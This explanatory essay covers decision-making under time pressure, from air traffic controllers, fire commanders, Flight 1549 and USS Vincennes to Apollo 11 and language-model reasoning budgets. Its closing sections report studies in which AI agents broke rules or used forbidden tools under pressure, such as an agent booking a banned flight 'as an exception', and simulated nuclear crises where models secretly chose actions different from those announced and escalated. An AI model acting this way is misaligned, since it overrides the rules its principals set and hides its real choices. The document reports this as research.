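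The amount of information also affects whether people simplify. *Strategy selection in decisions from givens* (Pachur, 2022) reviewed studies that displayed all the facts openly, so people had little searching to do. The share who still used a simple rule ranged from 0% to 81%. In two experiments by Pachur, more people used a simple rule when there were eight attributes than when there were four. Those who tried to weigh all eight were slow and often made mistakes in applying their method. Adding facts to an emergency display could therefore lead people to use a smaller part of it. Pachur also describes a study of airport customs officers deciding which passengers to search. For almost two thirds of the officers, take-the-best described their choices better than a rule that weighed everything.

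Here too, people who seem to switch rules may only be changing a threshold. Someone who considers the attributes in order of importance, and stops when one option's lead reaches a threshold, will seem to use take-the-best if the threshold is low and weighted adding if it is high. Experiments have not settled whether people change the rule or the threshold.

Most of this research uses students and artificial choices. Maule and Summers asked 220 experienced managers about a recent decision they had made under time pressure and found six ways of adapting. Some thought the pressure had made their decision worse, while others saw it as a helpful challenge. The managers were recalling and rating their own decisions, so the survey is stronger evidence that they adapted than that adapting worked.

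### Controllers who change their method

The French psychologist Jean-Claude Sperandio found similar changes among air traffic controllers who guide aircraft in to land, in studies published in 1971 and 1978. With only a few aircraft to handle, the controllers tried to give each one a direct route suited to its speed and performance. As the number rose, they considered fewer details about each aircraft and put more aircraft on standard routes at standard speeds. When that was no longer enough, they kept aircraft circling in holding patterns until there was room. In Miller's terms, they first filtered and approximated, then queued.

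These are good simplifications because the controllers gave up what mattered least. A direct route saves fuel and a few minutes, but keeping aircraft apart is essential, and standard routes make that easier because the aircraft behave more predictably.

Sperandio concluded that the number of aircraft does not by itself determine a controller's workload. If twice as many aircraft arrive but the controller switches to a method that takes half as much thought for each, the workload may hardly rise. This makes it harder for anyone deciding how much traffic to send a controller to see when that controller is close to the limit. A controller who is coping calmly may have several simpler methods left or may already be using the last one.

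The controllers also had their simpler methods ready. Other people had designed the standard routes and holding patterns in advance, and the controllers had used them many times. Switching to a simpler method is much harder for someone who has to invent it during the emergency.

### Recognising what to do

All the rules in the simulation start with a list of options. The psychologist Gary Klein found that experienced people in a hurry often don't make one. In a 1986 study, Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fireground commanders, the officers in charge at the scene of a fire, who had about 23 years' experience on average. The interviews covered 156 decision points, and at more than 80% of these the commanders said they had recognised the situation as a familiar type and done what usually works. The researchers found signs that a commander had compared options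 side by side at fewer than 12%.

Klein turned these findings into the *recognition-primed decision* model, which works as follows:

1. The commander recognises the situation as typical of a kind they know. With that come ideas about what to watch, what should happen next, what they can realistically achieve and what action normally works.
2. If the situation looks unfamiliar, or something happens that does not fit, the commander gathers more information and reconsiders what kind of situation it is.
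3. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the usual action in this particular case.
4. If the action seems likely to work, the commander takes it. If it nearly works, they adjust it, and if it fails, they imagine the next one that comes to mind.

In one rescue that Klein describes, a semi-conscious woman was lying across the supports of a road sign below an overpass. The commander imagined lifting her with one kind of harness, saw that it would be too difficult to fasten, and rejected another for similar reasons. He then thought of a belt that firefighters wear on ladders, imagined each step and went ahead. He had not foreseen that the belt would be too big for her, and she slipped through it, but the crew below caught her. The commander had considered several options in a very short time without ranking them against each other.

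In another of Klein's cases, a lieutenant's crew sprayed water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire, but it did not die down as it should have. The living room was also hotter than such a fire would make it, and strangely quiet. The lieutenant could not explain this, but ordered everyone out shortly before the floor collapsed. The main fire was in the basement. This is the second step of the model, in which events contradict the commander's expectations and the commander stops trusting the first assessment.

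Satisficing, a rule that the economist Herbert Simon described in the 1950s, means taking the first option that is good enough. It did very badly in the simulation by Payne and colleagues, with a relative accuracy of 0.18 even without a time limit. But the program considered its options in no useful order, whereas an expert tends to think of good ones first. Klein and colleagues later asked chess players to think aloud and found that the first move each player considered was usually far better than a random legal move. So recognition is fast because the expert did much of the work of choosing during years of practice.

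The fireground study relied on interviews after the event, so commanders may not have remembered a comparison that took two seconds, and their accounts may be neater than what happened. The study also does not show how often the commanders' method leads to the right decision.

In 2009 Klein published a joint paper with Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition. They agreed that expert intuition can be trusted under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available signs to predict what will happen, and the person must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighters and chess players largely meet these conditions, but people who pick stocks or forecast politics many years ahead do not. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel just as sure of an intuition when neither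 condition holds.

The feedback condition is hard to meet in rare emergencies. A fire officer may attend hundreds of fires, but someone watching for a nuclear attack has had no real ones to learn from. They can practise in simulations, but they will learn the patterns that the designers put in.

### US Airways Flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, soon after taking off from LaGuardia Airport in New York, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of Canada geese at about 2,800 feet and lost almost all thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the Airbus A320 on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later. All 155 people on board survived.

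About a minute after the birds struck, Sullenberger told the controller that he could not return to LaGuardia and might end up in the Hudson. He then asked about Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey, but soon decided that it was also out of reach. A little over two minutes after the strike, he said they were going into the river. He considered the possibilities largely one at a time, as Klein's commanders did, but he also ruled out both airports on one crucial question, whether the aircraft could glide that far, as in elimination by aspects.

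The checklist for losing both engines helped less than it might have, because it was written for an aircraft at cruising height, with plenty of time to restart them. The crew got through only about a third of it. Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that supplies electricity, well before the checklist called for it. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the accident, found that this decision improved the outcome.

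The investigators also used a flight simulator to test whether the aircraft could have reached a runway. When pilots turned back immediately after the bird strike, they landed at LaGuardia in seven of thirteen attempts and at Teterboro in one of two. But those pilots knew in advance what would happen and what they were supposed to do. The investigators then added a 35-second delay to allow time for recognising the problem and deciding on a response, and the simulated aircraft crashed before it reached LaGuardia.

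Only one attempt included the delay, which is not much evidence by itself. The result is easy to believe, though, because the aircraft was losing the height and speed it needed for the glide and was flying away from the runway until it turned. LaGuardia was out of reach within seconds, while the river remained available for minutes. If Sullenberger had spent half a minute comparing the two, he would have lost the chance to reach LaGuardia. Even the immediate return failed in six of thirteen attempts, and a real failure could have brought the aircraft down in a crowded city.

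Sullenberger's intuition met Kahneman and Klein's conditions in only part of the decision. He had never landed an airliner on water, and airlines did not train pilots for losing both engines so close to the ground. But on every approach, pilots judge whether a descending aircraft will reach a particular spot, and they find out within minutes whether they were right. That judgement decided the emergency, and Sullenberger had practised it for decades, over nearly 20,000 hours of flying.

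## When judgement breaks down instead

Sullenberger headed for the river because he judged that the aircraft could not glide to a runway. If the geese had struck at 8,000 feet instead of 2,800, he would almost certainly have turned back. He decided quickly and left a lot out, but his decision still depended on the most important fact, which was whether the aircraft could reach a runway.

A person's judgement has broken down if changing one decisive fact that they could have noticed would not change their response. This is true even if the response happens to be right. The fact has to be decisive because people who are only simplifying also ignore some facts.

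A real accident happens only once, so investigators can't change the fact and watch what happens, as experimenters can in a laboratory. They have to infer the answer from recordings, from how the person reacted to earlier changes, or from what others did with the same information. In a team, they also have to test each person separately, because a commander may respond sensibly to reports from someone who has stopped reading the screen properly.

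### Narrowed attention

In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed that strong emotion reduces the range of cues a person uses. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* (Diamond, Campbell and colleagues, 2007) explains that this narrowing helps with tasks that depend on one or two cues, because irrelevant cues drop out, but harms performance on tasks that depend on many. Narrowing can therefore simplify judgement or make it break down, depending on whether the person misses a decisive cue.

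In laboratory experiments, acute stress has a modest effect on thinking. Grant Shields, Matthew Sazma and Andrew Yonelinas found in a 2016 meta-analysis that it lowered scores by about 0.2 standard deviations on working memory, which holds information in mind for immediate use, and by about 0.3 on cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between tasks or rules. Someone who would normally score in the middle of the group would drop to about the 42nd percentile on working memory and the 38th on cognitive flexibility.

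They also found that stress made people worse at ignoring distractions. This is a problem for Easterbrook's account, because narrowed attention should make distractions easier to ignore. Dang (2017), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, objected that they had put several tasks in the wrong category and that the effect on inhibition was therefore still unknown. Shields (2017), in *Response*, replied that the categories followed earlier research.

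The effects of stress on choices are also small and depend on the task. A 2016 meta-analysis by Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand, covering 32 datasets and 1,829 people, found that stress made decisions worse by about 0.26 standard deviations on tasks where taking risks was a bad idea, and had almost no effect on other tasks. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, a meta-analysis of 11 studies, found no consistent change in how people choose between money now and more money later.

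Typical stressors in this research include giving a speech to unfriendly judges or holding a hand in iced water. Researchers cannot ethically make students believe they are about to die. A small average effect can also result from a few people breaking down completely while many others hardly change. The experiments are good evidence that stress slightly impairs some of the abilities that judgement needs, but they provide little evidence about how often judgement collapses in real danger.

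### What Yerkes and Dodson tested

Many textbooks give a simpler account of stress, in which performance rises with arousal up to some middle level and then falls. They draw this as an upside-down U and call it the Yerkes-Dodson law, after an experiment on 40 mice.

Yerkes and Dodson's *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation* (1908) examined how fast mice learned to enter a white box and avoid a black one. A mouse that started into the black box got an electric shock. Each mouse had ten trials every morning until it had made no mistakes for three days in a row. The researchers varied the strength of the shock and the difference in brightness between the boxes.

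When the boxes were easy to tell apart, the mice needed 82.5 trials on average with the weakest shock and 42.5 with the strongest. With a medium difference in brightness, they needed at least 187 trials with a weak shock, 80 with a medium one and 155 with a strong one. When the boxes were hard to tell apart, a fairly weak shock worked best, with the mice needing 120 trials, compared with 195 for the strongest shock used in that condition.

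Yerkes and Dodson originally found that the best strength of shock depended on the difficulty of the task, and that performance on the easy task did not fall at the strongest shocks. Diamond and colleagues describe how prominent psychologists in the 1950s, including Donald Hebb, drew a single hump-shaped curve without citing the mouse experiments, and how later researchers attached Yerkes and Dodson's name to it. *A Multiple-Well Framework for Human Perceptual Decision-Making* still presented this curve as the Yerkes-Dodson law in 2026.

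Even the original law has little bearing on emergencies. Yerkes and Dodson measured how many trials mice took to learn a habit, not how well a trained animal performed in a crisis. They never measured arousal, and the shock was a penalty for mistakes, so a stronger one also gave the mice more reason to learn. Each group had only two or four mice, and the paper has no statistical tests. In 1957, P. L. Broadhurst found a similar interaction between difficulty and motivation in rats that had to escape from under water. But none of this shows that a controller or a missile crew needs moderate stress. In *From law to folklore*, Corbett (2015) found no empirical basis for managers keeping stress up to get better work.

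### Frantic search, freezing and fixation

In their 1977 book *Decision Making*, Irving Janis and Leon Mann described how people may become *hypervigilant* when they see serious danger in every option and believe there is a better one but no time to find it. They search frantically, jump between possibilities and then seize on whatever seems to offer immediate relief.

Giora Keinan tested part of this idea in 1987 with 101 students, who solved multiple-choice problems on a computer with no time limit. Students who expected electric shocks were more likely to answer before they had looked at every option, and they looked through the options less systematically. How students searched was related to whether they answered correctly.

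But a hurried search is not always a breakdown of judgement. In 1997 Joan Johnston, James Driskell and Eduardo Salas trained Navy personnel to identify contacts on a simulated radar display. Some learned to go through all the information in order, and others learned to scan quickly for what they needed. Those who scanned quickly did better, with or without added stress. By the test above, they were simplifying, because they still picked up the facts that decided each case.

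*Freezing* seems easier to recognise. A passenger who stays seated as smoke fills the cabin is behaving as they would if the air were clear. Drawing largely on accounts from witnesses and survivors of disasters, the psychologist John Leach roughly estimates that up to three quarters of people are stunned at first and only 10–15% stay fairly calm. Some freezing may be useful. Karin Roelofs, who studies it in the laboratory, describes a brief state in which the heart slows while the person takes in the threat and prepares to act. Freezing has become a breakdown if the person still doesn't move once the way out is clear.

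Someone who *fixates* keeps acting on their first reading of the situation and no longer revises it when new evidence arrives. In 1984 David Woods analysed how experienced nuclear power plant crews handled simulated emergencies. The crews caught about half of their slips in carrying out actions but none of their mistaken diagnoses. Only someone with a fresh view of the problem corrected the diagnoses. This is fairly strong evidence, because the researchers knew the true state of the simulated plant.

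Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton extended the idea to whole organisations in 1981. They argued that organisations under threat use less information, fall back on familiar routines and concentrate control at the top, a response they called *threat rigidity*. It can help if the threat is familiar, but not if the situation has changed and the routine no longer fits.

Their evidence came largely from research on individuals and small groups and from case studies of organisations. Later experiments support only part of the theory. Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly put 24 groups of management students through a business simulation in 1985. Groups under threat used less information, but control did not become more concentrated. Driskell and Salas even found in 1991 that stress made senior members of Navy pairs more willing to listen to their partners.

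### Seven minutes aboard USS Vincennes

On the morning of 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on its way to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and military aircraft. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry behind the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The ship's Aegis combat system, which links its radar, computers and missiles, had recorded its data on tape, so the investigators could compare this data with what the crew remembered. Distances in the table are in nautical miles, and times are in UTC.

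| Time | What the system recorded | What the crew reported or recalled | What the captain and ship were doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft 47 miles away, sending code 6760 in a mode that airliners use | "Unknown, assumed enemy" | Firing on the gunboats |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, about 4,000 feet, climbing | First radio warning to the aircraft | Firing on the gunboats |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only code 6760 | A military code, so an F-14 fighter | A gun jams and the ship turns hard at 30 knots |
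| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | F-14, though one officer calls out that it may be an airliner | Captain raises a hand to acknowledge the officer, and the ship gets agreement to fire at 20 miles after warnings |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet, climbing | Some crew members later recall a descent | Captain holds fire at 20 miles |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, then 14 miles, 12,000 feet | Descending and speeding up | Captain decides to fire |
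| 06:54 | 10 miles and 12,950 feet at launch, 13,500 feet when hit | About 7,800 feet, 445 knots, descending | Captain turns the firing key |

Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He spent most of that time concentrating on the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate danger. The large screens in front of him could show an aircraft's course and speed but not changes in its altitude. Altitude appeared on small readouts, which he normally left to specialists. The officer advising him on air defence did not check the readout directly in front of him, which would have shown that the aircraft was climbing.

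The first serious error came from a device that reads aircraft identification codes. An operator selected the airliner as it left the airport, but for almost 90 seconds the device kept picking up signals from near the runway instead of following the aircraft. It probably detected a military plane on the ground. The operator responded to what the device displayed, so his judgement had not broken down at that point.

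The tactical information coordinator, who passed updates to the captain's team, showed the clearest sign of breakdown. After hearing the F-14 report, he queried the aircraft again and got only the mode that airliners use, which was not conclusive because military aircraft could use it too. But in the last minute he repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending, while his own readout should have shown it climbing. If the investigators are right about what was on his screen, he was no longer basing his reports on it.

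Rogers's decision is harder to judge. He held fire at 20 miles, partly because nobody had detected a fighter's radar, which suggests that evidence could still sway him. It is uncertain whether a correct report of the height would have stopped him, and senior officers disagreed. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought this one fact would probably not have been decisive. General George Crist of Central Command thought the last report "may have been pivotal". Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's system.

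### Stress, displays or the situation

Fogarty had asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the crew's memories differed so much from the tapes. With their advice, he concluded that stress and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. The coordinator was already convinced that he was watching an F-14 attack, and may have perceived what fitted that belief. The investigators called this "scenario fulfillment".

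Stress is a plausible explanation, but nobody had measured the crew's stress. The specialists arrived after the hearings had ended, and much of their evidence was the mismatch they were trying to explain. Fogarty also suggested a simpler explanation. If the coordinator called out only the distance, listeners could have taken "eleven, ten, nine" to mean thousands of feet. Or the coordinator may have misread distance as height.

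The recordings suggest that a changed track number added to the confusion. The airliner's track number was at first 4474, but the system then changed it to 4131. At 06:52 an operator called up 4474 and got a different aircraft, 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. Crew members remembered the airliner flying at 445 knots, but it never exceeded about 385. Several of them also recalled a height of 7,800 feet, which matches the height of the falling wreckage 33 seconds after the missile struck.

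The tactical situation made the wrong reading easy to believe. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence had warned of attacks that weekend, and the airliner was 27 minutes late and did not answer the warnings. US ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft or vessels in the previous month, and only two were airliners. But crews challenged only contacts that worried them, so that record is a poor measure of how rare airliners were. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one regional control centre in a single week that July.

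Another American ship, USS Sides, was tracking the aircraft. Two of its crew recalled identifying the aircraft as a regular civilian flight. Their captain judged it no threat, partly because F-14s had little ability to attack ships. Comparing the two ships doesn't isolate the effect of stress, because Sides was about 18 miles from Vincennes, was not fighting gunboats and was not in the aircraft's path.

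Early leaks, which Time reported in *Blaming Men Not Machines*, blamed the sailors. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, warn against stopping at that explanation. People who know that a decision ended badly judge it more harshly and overestimate what the decision-maker could have known. Woods and Cook recall a 1947 study by Paul Fitts and R. E. Jones, which showed that confusing instruments and controls led pilots into predictable mistakes. Accident investigators had blamed the pilots for those mistakes.

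Poor display design is the best supported of the three explanations, since the records show that the device was monitoring the wrong place and the large screens did not show changes in height. The situation explains why an attack seemed likely. Stress may explain why the coordinator and his listeners did not correct the mistake, but that is an inference. Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, but the design may still have made the mistake more likely.

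### The Mann Gulch fire

Vincennes still had a working chain of command, but a crew of firefighters lost theirs in Mann Gulch, Montana, on 5 August 1949. Fifteen smokejumpers had parachuted in and met a local fireguard. They expected a routine fire, but it crossed the gulch and came up the slope towards them. Their foreman, Wagner Dodge, told them to drop their tools. He then set light to the grass ahead so that they could lie down in the burnt patch, where the main fire would have no fuel. Nobody joined him, and 13 men died. Dodge survived in the ashes, and two others reached safety over the ridge.

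In a 1993 article that made the fire famous, the organisational theorist Karl Weick argued that the men's understanding of the situation and the structure of the group collapsed together. The order to drop their tools left them unsure what they were as a crew, and their leader no longer made sense to them when he lit another fire. Each man then ran for himself, without the group that might have helped him understand what was happening.

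Weick relies heavily on *Young Men and Fire*, Norman Maclean's book about the disaster, and has to guess what the men who died were thinking. Thomas Basbøll, a critic of Weick's scholarship, argues that Weick also misreports parts of the book. Richard Rothermel, a fire scientist, reconstructed the fire's speed in 1993 and called the attempt to outrun it a race that could not be won. On that view, most of the men died because they had run out of time, whatever state the group was in.

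The individual runners' judgement may not have broken down. They had never learned to use an escape fire, and running from flames is normally a good rule. Two of the three survivors had run. We can't apply the test, because nobody can know whether the runners would have stopped if Dodge had been able to explain his plan. Mann Gulch is good evidence that a group can lose its coordination in minutes, but weak evidence for Weick's explanation of why.

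### What reduces breakdown

Fogarty recommended that the Aegis designers consider showing height on the large screens, and that the Navy study how stress affects crews on such ships. In 1990 the Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. One result was an experimental display that showed an aircraft's height over time and listed the evidence for and against its current identification. In simulator tests, officers using the display spotted important contacts earlier and asked fewer clarifying questions.

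TADMUS also produced team training, in which Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty taught naval teams to recognise signs of stress and pass on information before anyone asked for it. In their 1999 experiment, these teams improved and did better than a control group. Both results come from simulations with small numbers of officers, so they don't show whether the Navy has prevented another Vincennes.

*Stress exposure training* prepares people in three stages. They learn what stress does, practise ways of coping with it, and then do their task while trainers gradually add noise, time pressure or other stressors. In 1996 Teri Saunders and colleagues combined 37 studies of a closely related method, stress inoculation training, with 1,837 participants in total. Its correlation with performance was about 0.3, roughly equivalent to 65% of trained people scoring above the median, compared with 35% of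 untrained people. The effect on performance anxiety was larger, at about 0.5. However, many of the studies involved students worried about exams or public speaking, who face much milder threats than a ship's crew.

Checklists have some of the best evidence. In a study published in 2013, Alexander Arriaga and colleagues ran 17 operating-theatre teams through 106 simulated emergencies, such as cardiac arrest and severe bleeding. The teams missed 23% of the essential steps from memory and 6% with checklists. But a checklist mainly prevents people from forgetting steps. It doesn't help a team that has picked the wrong checklist, and it may not fit the situation, as Sullenberger's crew found when theirs was written for a plane at cruising height.

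Ambulance crews describe the same strengths and limits. For *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 US emergency medical clinicians. Some said they rely on protocols because people under pressure perform only at the level of their training. They also described tunnel vision, concentrating on urgent treatment and missing other information. Hou and colleagues did not test any remedies, but they cite a study by Vicki LeBlanc and colleagues, who tested paramedics under high stress in a simulated cardiac emergency. The paramedics carried out well-rehearsed checklist actions as well as usual, but their communication, memory of the case and overall performance got worse.

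The crews also guard against fixation by expecting the dispatcher's description to be wrong and assessing every patient afresh. One emergency medical technician had several times answered calls for abdominal pain and found the patient in full cardiac arrest.

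## How machines behave under a deadline

A computer can run out of time as easily as an ambulance crew can, though it doesn't panic. When it has more work than time, it can drop less important tasks, look up an answer worked out earlier, or stop reasoning early and give the best answer it has. People usually decide in advance what it may leave out.

### Dropping work: the Apollo 11 alarms

On 20 July 1969, about five minutes into the engine burn that was taking the lander down to the Moon, Neil Armstrong reported a program alarm numbered 1202. Michael Collins, who was orbiting overhead, began looking the number up in his checklist. Purdue University's *Stephen Bales, 26 year old Guido for Apollo 11* includes his account of hearing mission control tell the crew to carry on before he had found it. The alarm meant that the lander's computer had no room for another job. It came about as follows:

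1. The computer switched rapidly between many jobs and gave priority to the most important. Discover's *Hal Laning* credits this system to the engineer of that name.
2. A fault in the connection to the rendezvous radar, which the crew would need later to find Collins's spacecraft, flooded the computer with meaningless signals. Don Eyles, one of the programmers, estimates that these took up about 13% of its time (Eyles (2004), in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer*).
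3. Landing jobs no longer finished on time. New ones kept starting on schedule, while the unfinished ones held on to their memory.
4. When a new job found no free memory, the computer raised the alarm and restarted itself.
5. The restart brought back the essential jobs, such as steering the engine and running the crew's display, but not the ones that had piled up.

The computer did this five times on the way down, and the lander touched down safely. Engineers call this *load shedding*. It simplified the computer's work without a loss of control, because the commands to the engine still depended on the lander's height and speed.

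The engineers who designed the restart did not know about the radar fault, and didn't need to, because they had ranked the jobs by importance instead of trying to list everything that could overload the computer. But load shedding works only if the ranking still makes sense in the emergency and the essential jobs fit into the time left. If the radar had taken half of the computer's time, restarting would probably not have helped.

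Mission control had also prepared for its part, deciding whether to call off the landing. Monash Lens' *Koos control* (2019) describes how the simulation supervisor, Dick Koos, deliberately crashed the computer during a practice landing on 5 July. The controllers called off that landing, then learned that they should have continued. They drew up a list of the alarms that would justify stopping, which let them answer Armstrong within about half a minute.

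### Looking up an answer

A program can also work out the best action for every situation in advance and store the results in a table, as some collision-avoidance equipment on airliners does. The calculation may take days, but looking up the answer takes almost no time.

Tables grow very quickly as measurements are added. If a table divides each of five measurements into ten levels, it needs 100,000 entries. With ten measurements, it needs ten billion. Designers therefore use coarse levels and leave out some measurements, which the machine cannot add back during an emergency. The engine checklist on Flight 1549 had a similar weakness because it was written for an aircraft at a much higher altitude.

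### Stopping early: reasoning budgets

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can limit the length of this reasoning by setting a *reasoning budget*, measured in *tokens* (words or parts of words). Since each token takes time to write, the budget acts as a rough deadline.

More reasoning often helps on mathematics, though with diminishing returns. In *s1: Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues kept their model reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it would have stopped. Its score on 30 difficult competition problems rose from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems, and then levelled off.

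A model that has to stop partway through its reasoning can do worse than one that answers without reasoning first. Wenjie Ma and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) by making a model skip its usual working and write out a solution straight away. With a budget of 700 tokens, the model scored 51.3% on a set of competition problems when it skipped the working, compared with 28.9% when it reasoned as usual. The radar operator's slow, careful method had the same problem under a short deadline.

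On some tasks, extra reasoning makes a model's answers worse. Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues found this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), for example on simple counting questions that contained irrelevant information. Even for one model, the effect of a larger reasoning budget on accuracy depends on the kind of task, so developers have to measure it for each kind.

These experiments counted tokens, but in an emergency the answer has to arrive in time. *Late but Valuable* (2026) had a model make 1,200 accept-or-reject decisions in a fast mode and 1,200 in a mode that allowed it to think. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, about 96% of the fast answers arrived on time, but only 45% of the answers from the thinking mode did. The average gain from thinking was more than ten times as large for answers with over 400 thinking tokens as for those with none, but all the long answers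 were late.

The deadline also excluded a larger share of acceptances than rejections. In the thinking mode, the model typically took 4.6 seconds to accept and 2 seconds to reject, so about half of the rejections were on time but only a fifth of the acceptances were. The model accepted in 19% of all its answers in this mode but in only about 8% of those that met the deadline, so the on-time answers alone would make it seem much more reluctant to accept than it was.

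A language model can't tell how much time has passed unless its text includes the time, and even then it may not plan well around a limit. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of models negotiated under a deadline. Some pairs were told the deadline only once, some saw a countdown in seconds at every turn, and others got repeated reminders to act with urgency, without numbers. The countdown helped them close more deals, but the vague reminders helped even more. The models apparently had trouble working out what a given number of seconds meant for their next offer. The study tested negotiation, and models may plan better on tasks where they can predict how long each step will take.

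### Agents that hear time is short

An *agent* is a language model that can act, for example by running programs or making bookings. An agent that is short of time might skip a safety check or break a rule. In two recent experiments, agents broke rules under pressure, but neither experiment isolated the effect of time pressure.

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave agents a task, a safe tool for doing it and a forbidden tool that would also work. They warned the agents of the harm the forbidden tool would cause. The safe tool always returned an error, and the agents then received up to twelve increasingly insistent messages. In the scenarios about time, the deadline shrank from more than six months to less than an hour. Other scenarios used different pressures, such as the threat of financial losses or the offer of more power.

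By the end, the agents had used the forbidden tool in 46.9% of scenarios on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, at 79%. All six kinds of pressure, including time pressure, raised the rates of the four models the researchers examined most closely. When asked, the models almost always agreed that the forbidden tools were unsafe.

These rates are hard to apply to real deadlines. An agent could take up to 12 turns before the first message and up to 156 by the end, and a single use of the forbidden tool at any point counted toward the rate. Some of the increase may come from having more chances to use that tool, or from the safe tool's repeated failures. The deadline also existed only in the messages, so waiting an hour would have left an agent no worse off than acting at once.

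In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) gave agents rules that got in the way of their tasks. One agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without using a plane. It searched for trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, and booked a flight "as an exception". When the request did not stress urgency, the agent again found no permitted route, but it explained this instead of booking a flight.

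Across all the tasks, GPT-4o kept 71% of the rules under low pressure but only 55% under high pressure, while the share of tasks it completed rose from 61% to 69%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule-keeping fell from 69% to 47%, and it also completed fewer tasks. Asking GPT-4o to check its own plan for violations did not help. Hiding signs of urgency from the part of the system that made the plans helped Gemini considerably and GPT-4o slightly. But some of these tasks could not be completed without breaking a rule, and a deadline that is merely tight may have less effect.

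The agent that booked the flight was still responding to the train times, and would presumably have booked a train if one had arrived by nine, so it had not broken down in the sense used for the crew of Vincennes. Its mistake was to meet the deadline by breaking the rule it was supposed to keep. Sperandio's controllers, by contrast, gave up direct routes but still kept the aircraft apart.

Newer models do not always get worse under pressure. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) measured how often agents broke rules in simulated financial work. GPT-5.4 broke them 11.4% of the time without encouragement and 9.4% of the time when another character in the simulation pressed it to. For Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, the rate rose from 29.5% to 48.1%. The study tested social pressure, not time pressure, but both models broke rules even without encouragement, which shows that an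 agent with a target to meet may do so when nobody is hurrying it.

### Nuclear crises with a final turn

The most widely reported experiment on models and deadlines is a set of simulated nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Payne is a professor of strategy at King's College London, not the Payne who studied choices between gambles. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

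Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose from a ladder of 30 actions described in words, which Payne scored from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (all-out nuclear war). All-out conventional war scored 100, and the first use of a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning one aimed at a military target, scored 450. The side that chose the higher-scoring action gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game.

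Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The win counts in the table exclude games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
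| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most under a deadline. In open-ended games it usually said it would show restraint and did, even while losing, and it reached the tactical nuclear level in only 17% of them. In games with a deadline, it reached that level every time. One scenario awarded a mining concession to whichever side held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn, wrote that it would have no later chance to recover, ordered a limited nuclear strike and won. In another game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won.

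At least one side reached the tactical nuclear level in 95% of the games. The only exception was an open-ended game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder. Nuclear moves also seldom made the opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of them, a figure that includes mere threats, and after 18% of those at the tactical level or above. (Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) gives the 25% as the response to nuclear use.)

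### A last turn is not a shorter time to think

A deadline can change a decision even when it doesn't reduce the time to think. Suppose a losing player has a 40% chance of recovering by holding back while many turns remain, but no chance on the last turn. A nuclear strike has a 30% chance of winning the game at any point. A player who cares only about winning should hold back until the last turn and then strike if still losing, however much time they have to think.

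GPT-5.2's strike in the mining game fits this reasoning. Payne describes no limit on how long a model could think during a turn, and the models wrote out the same assessments and forecasts in both kinds of game. His results are therefore evidence about how models behave when they are running out of turns, but not about how they behave with less time to think. An experimenter could separate the two by varying the final turn and the reasoning budget independently.

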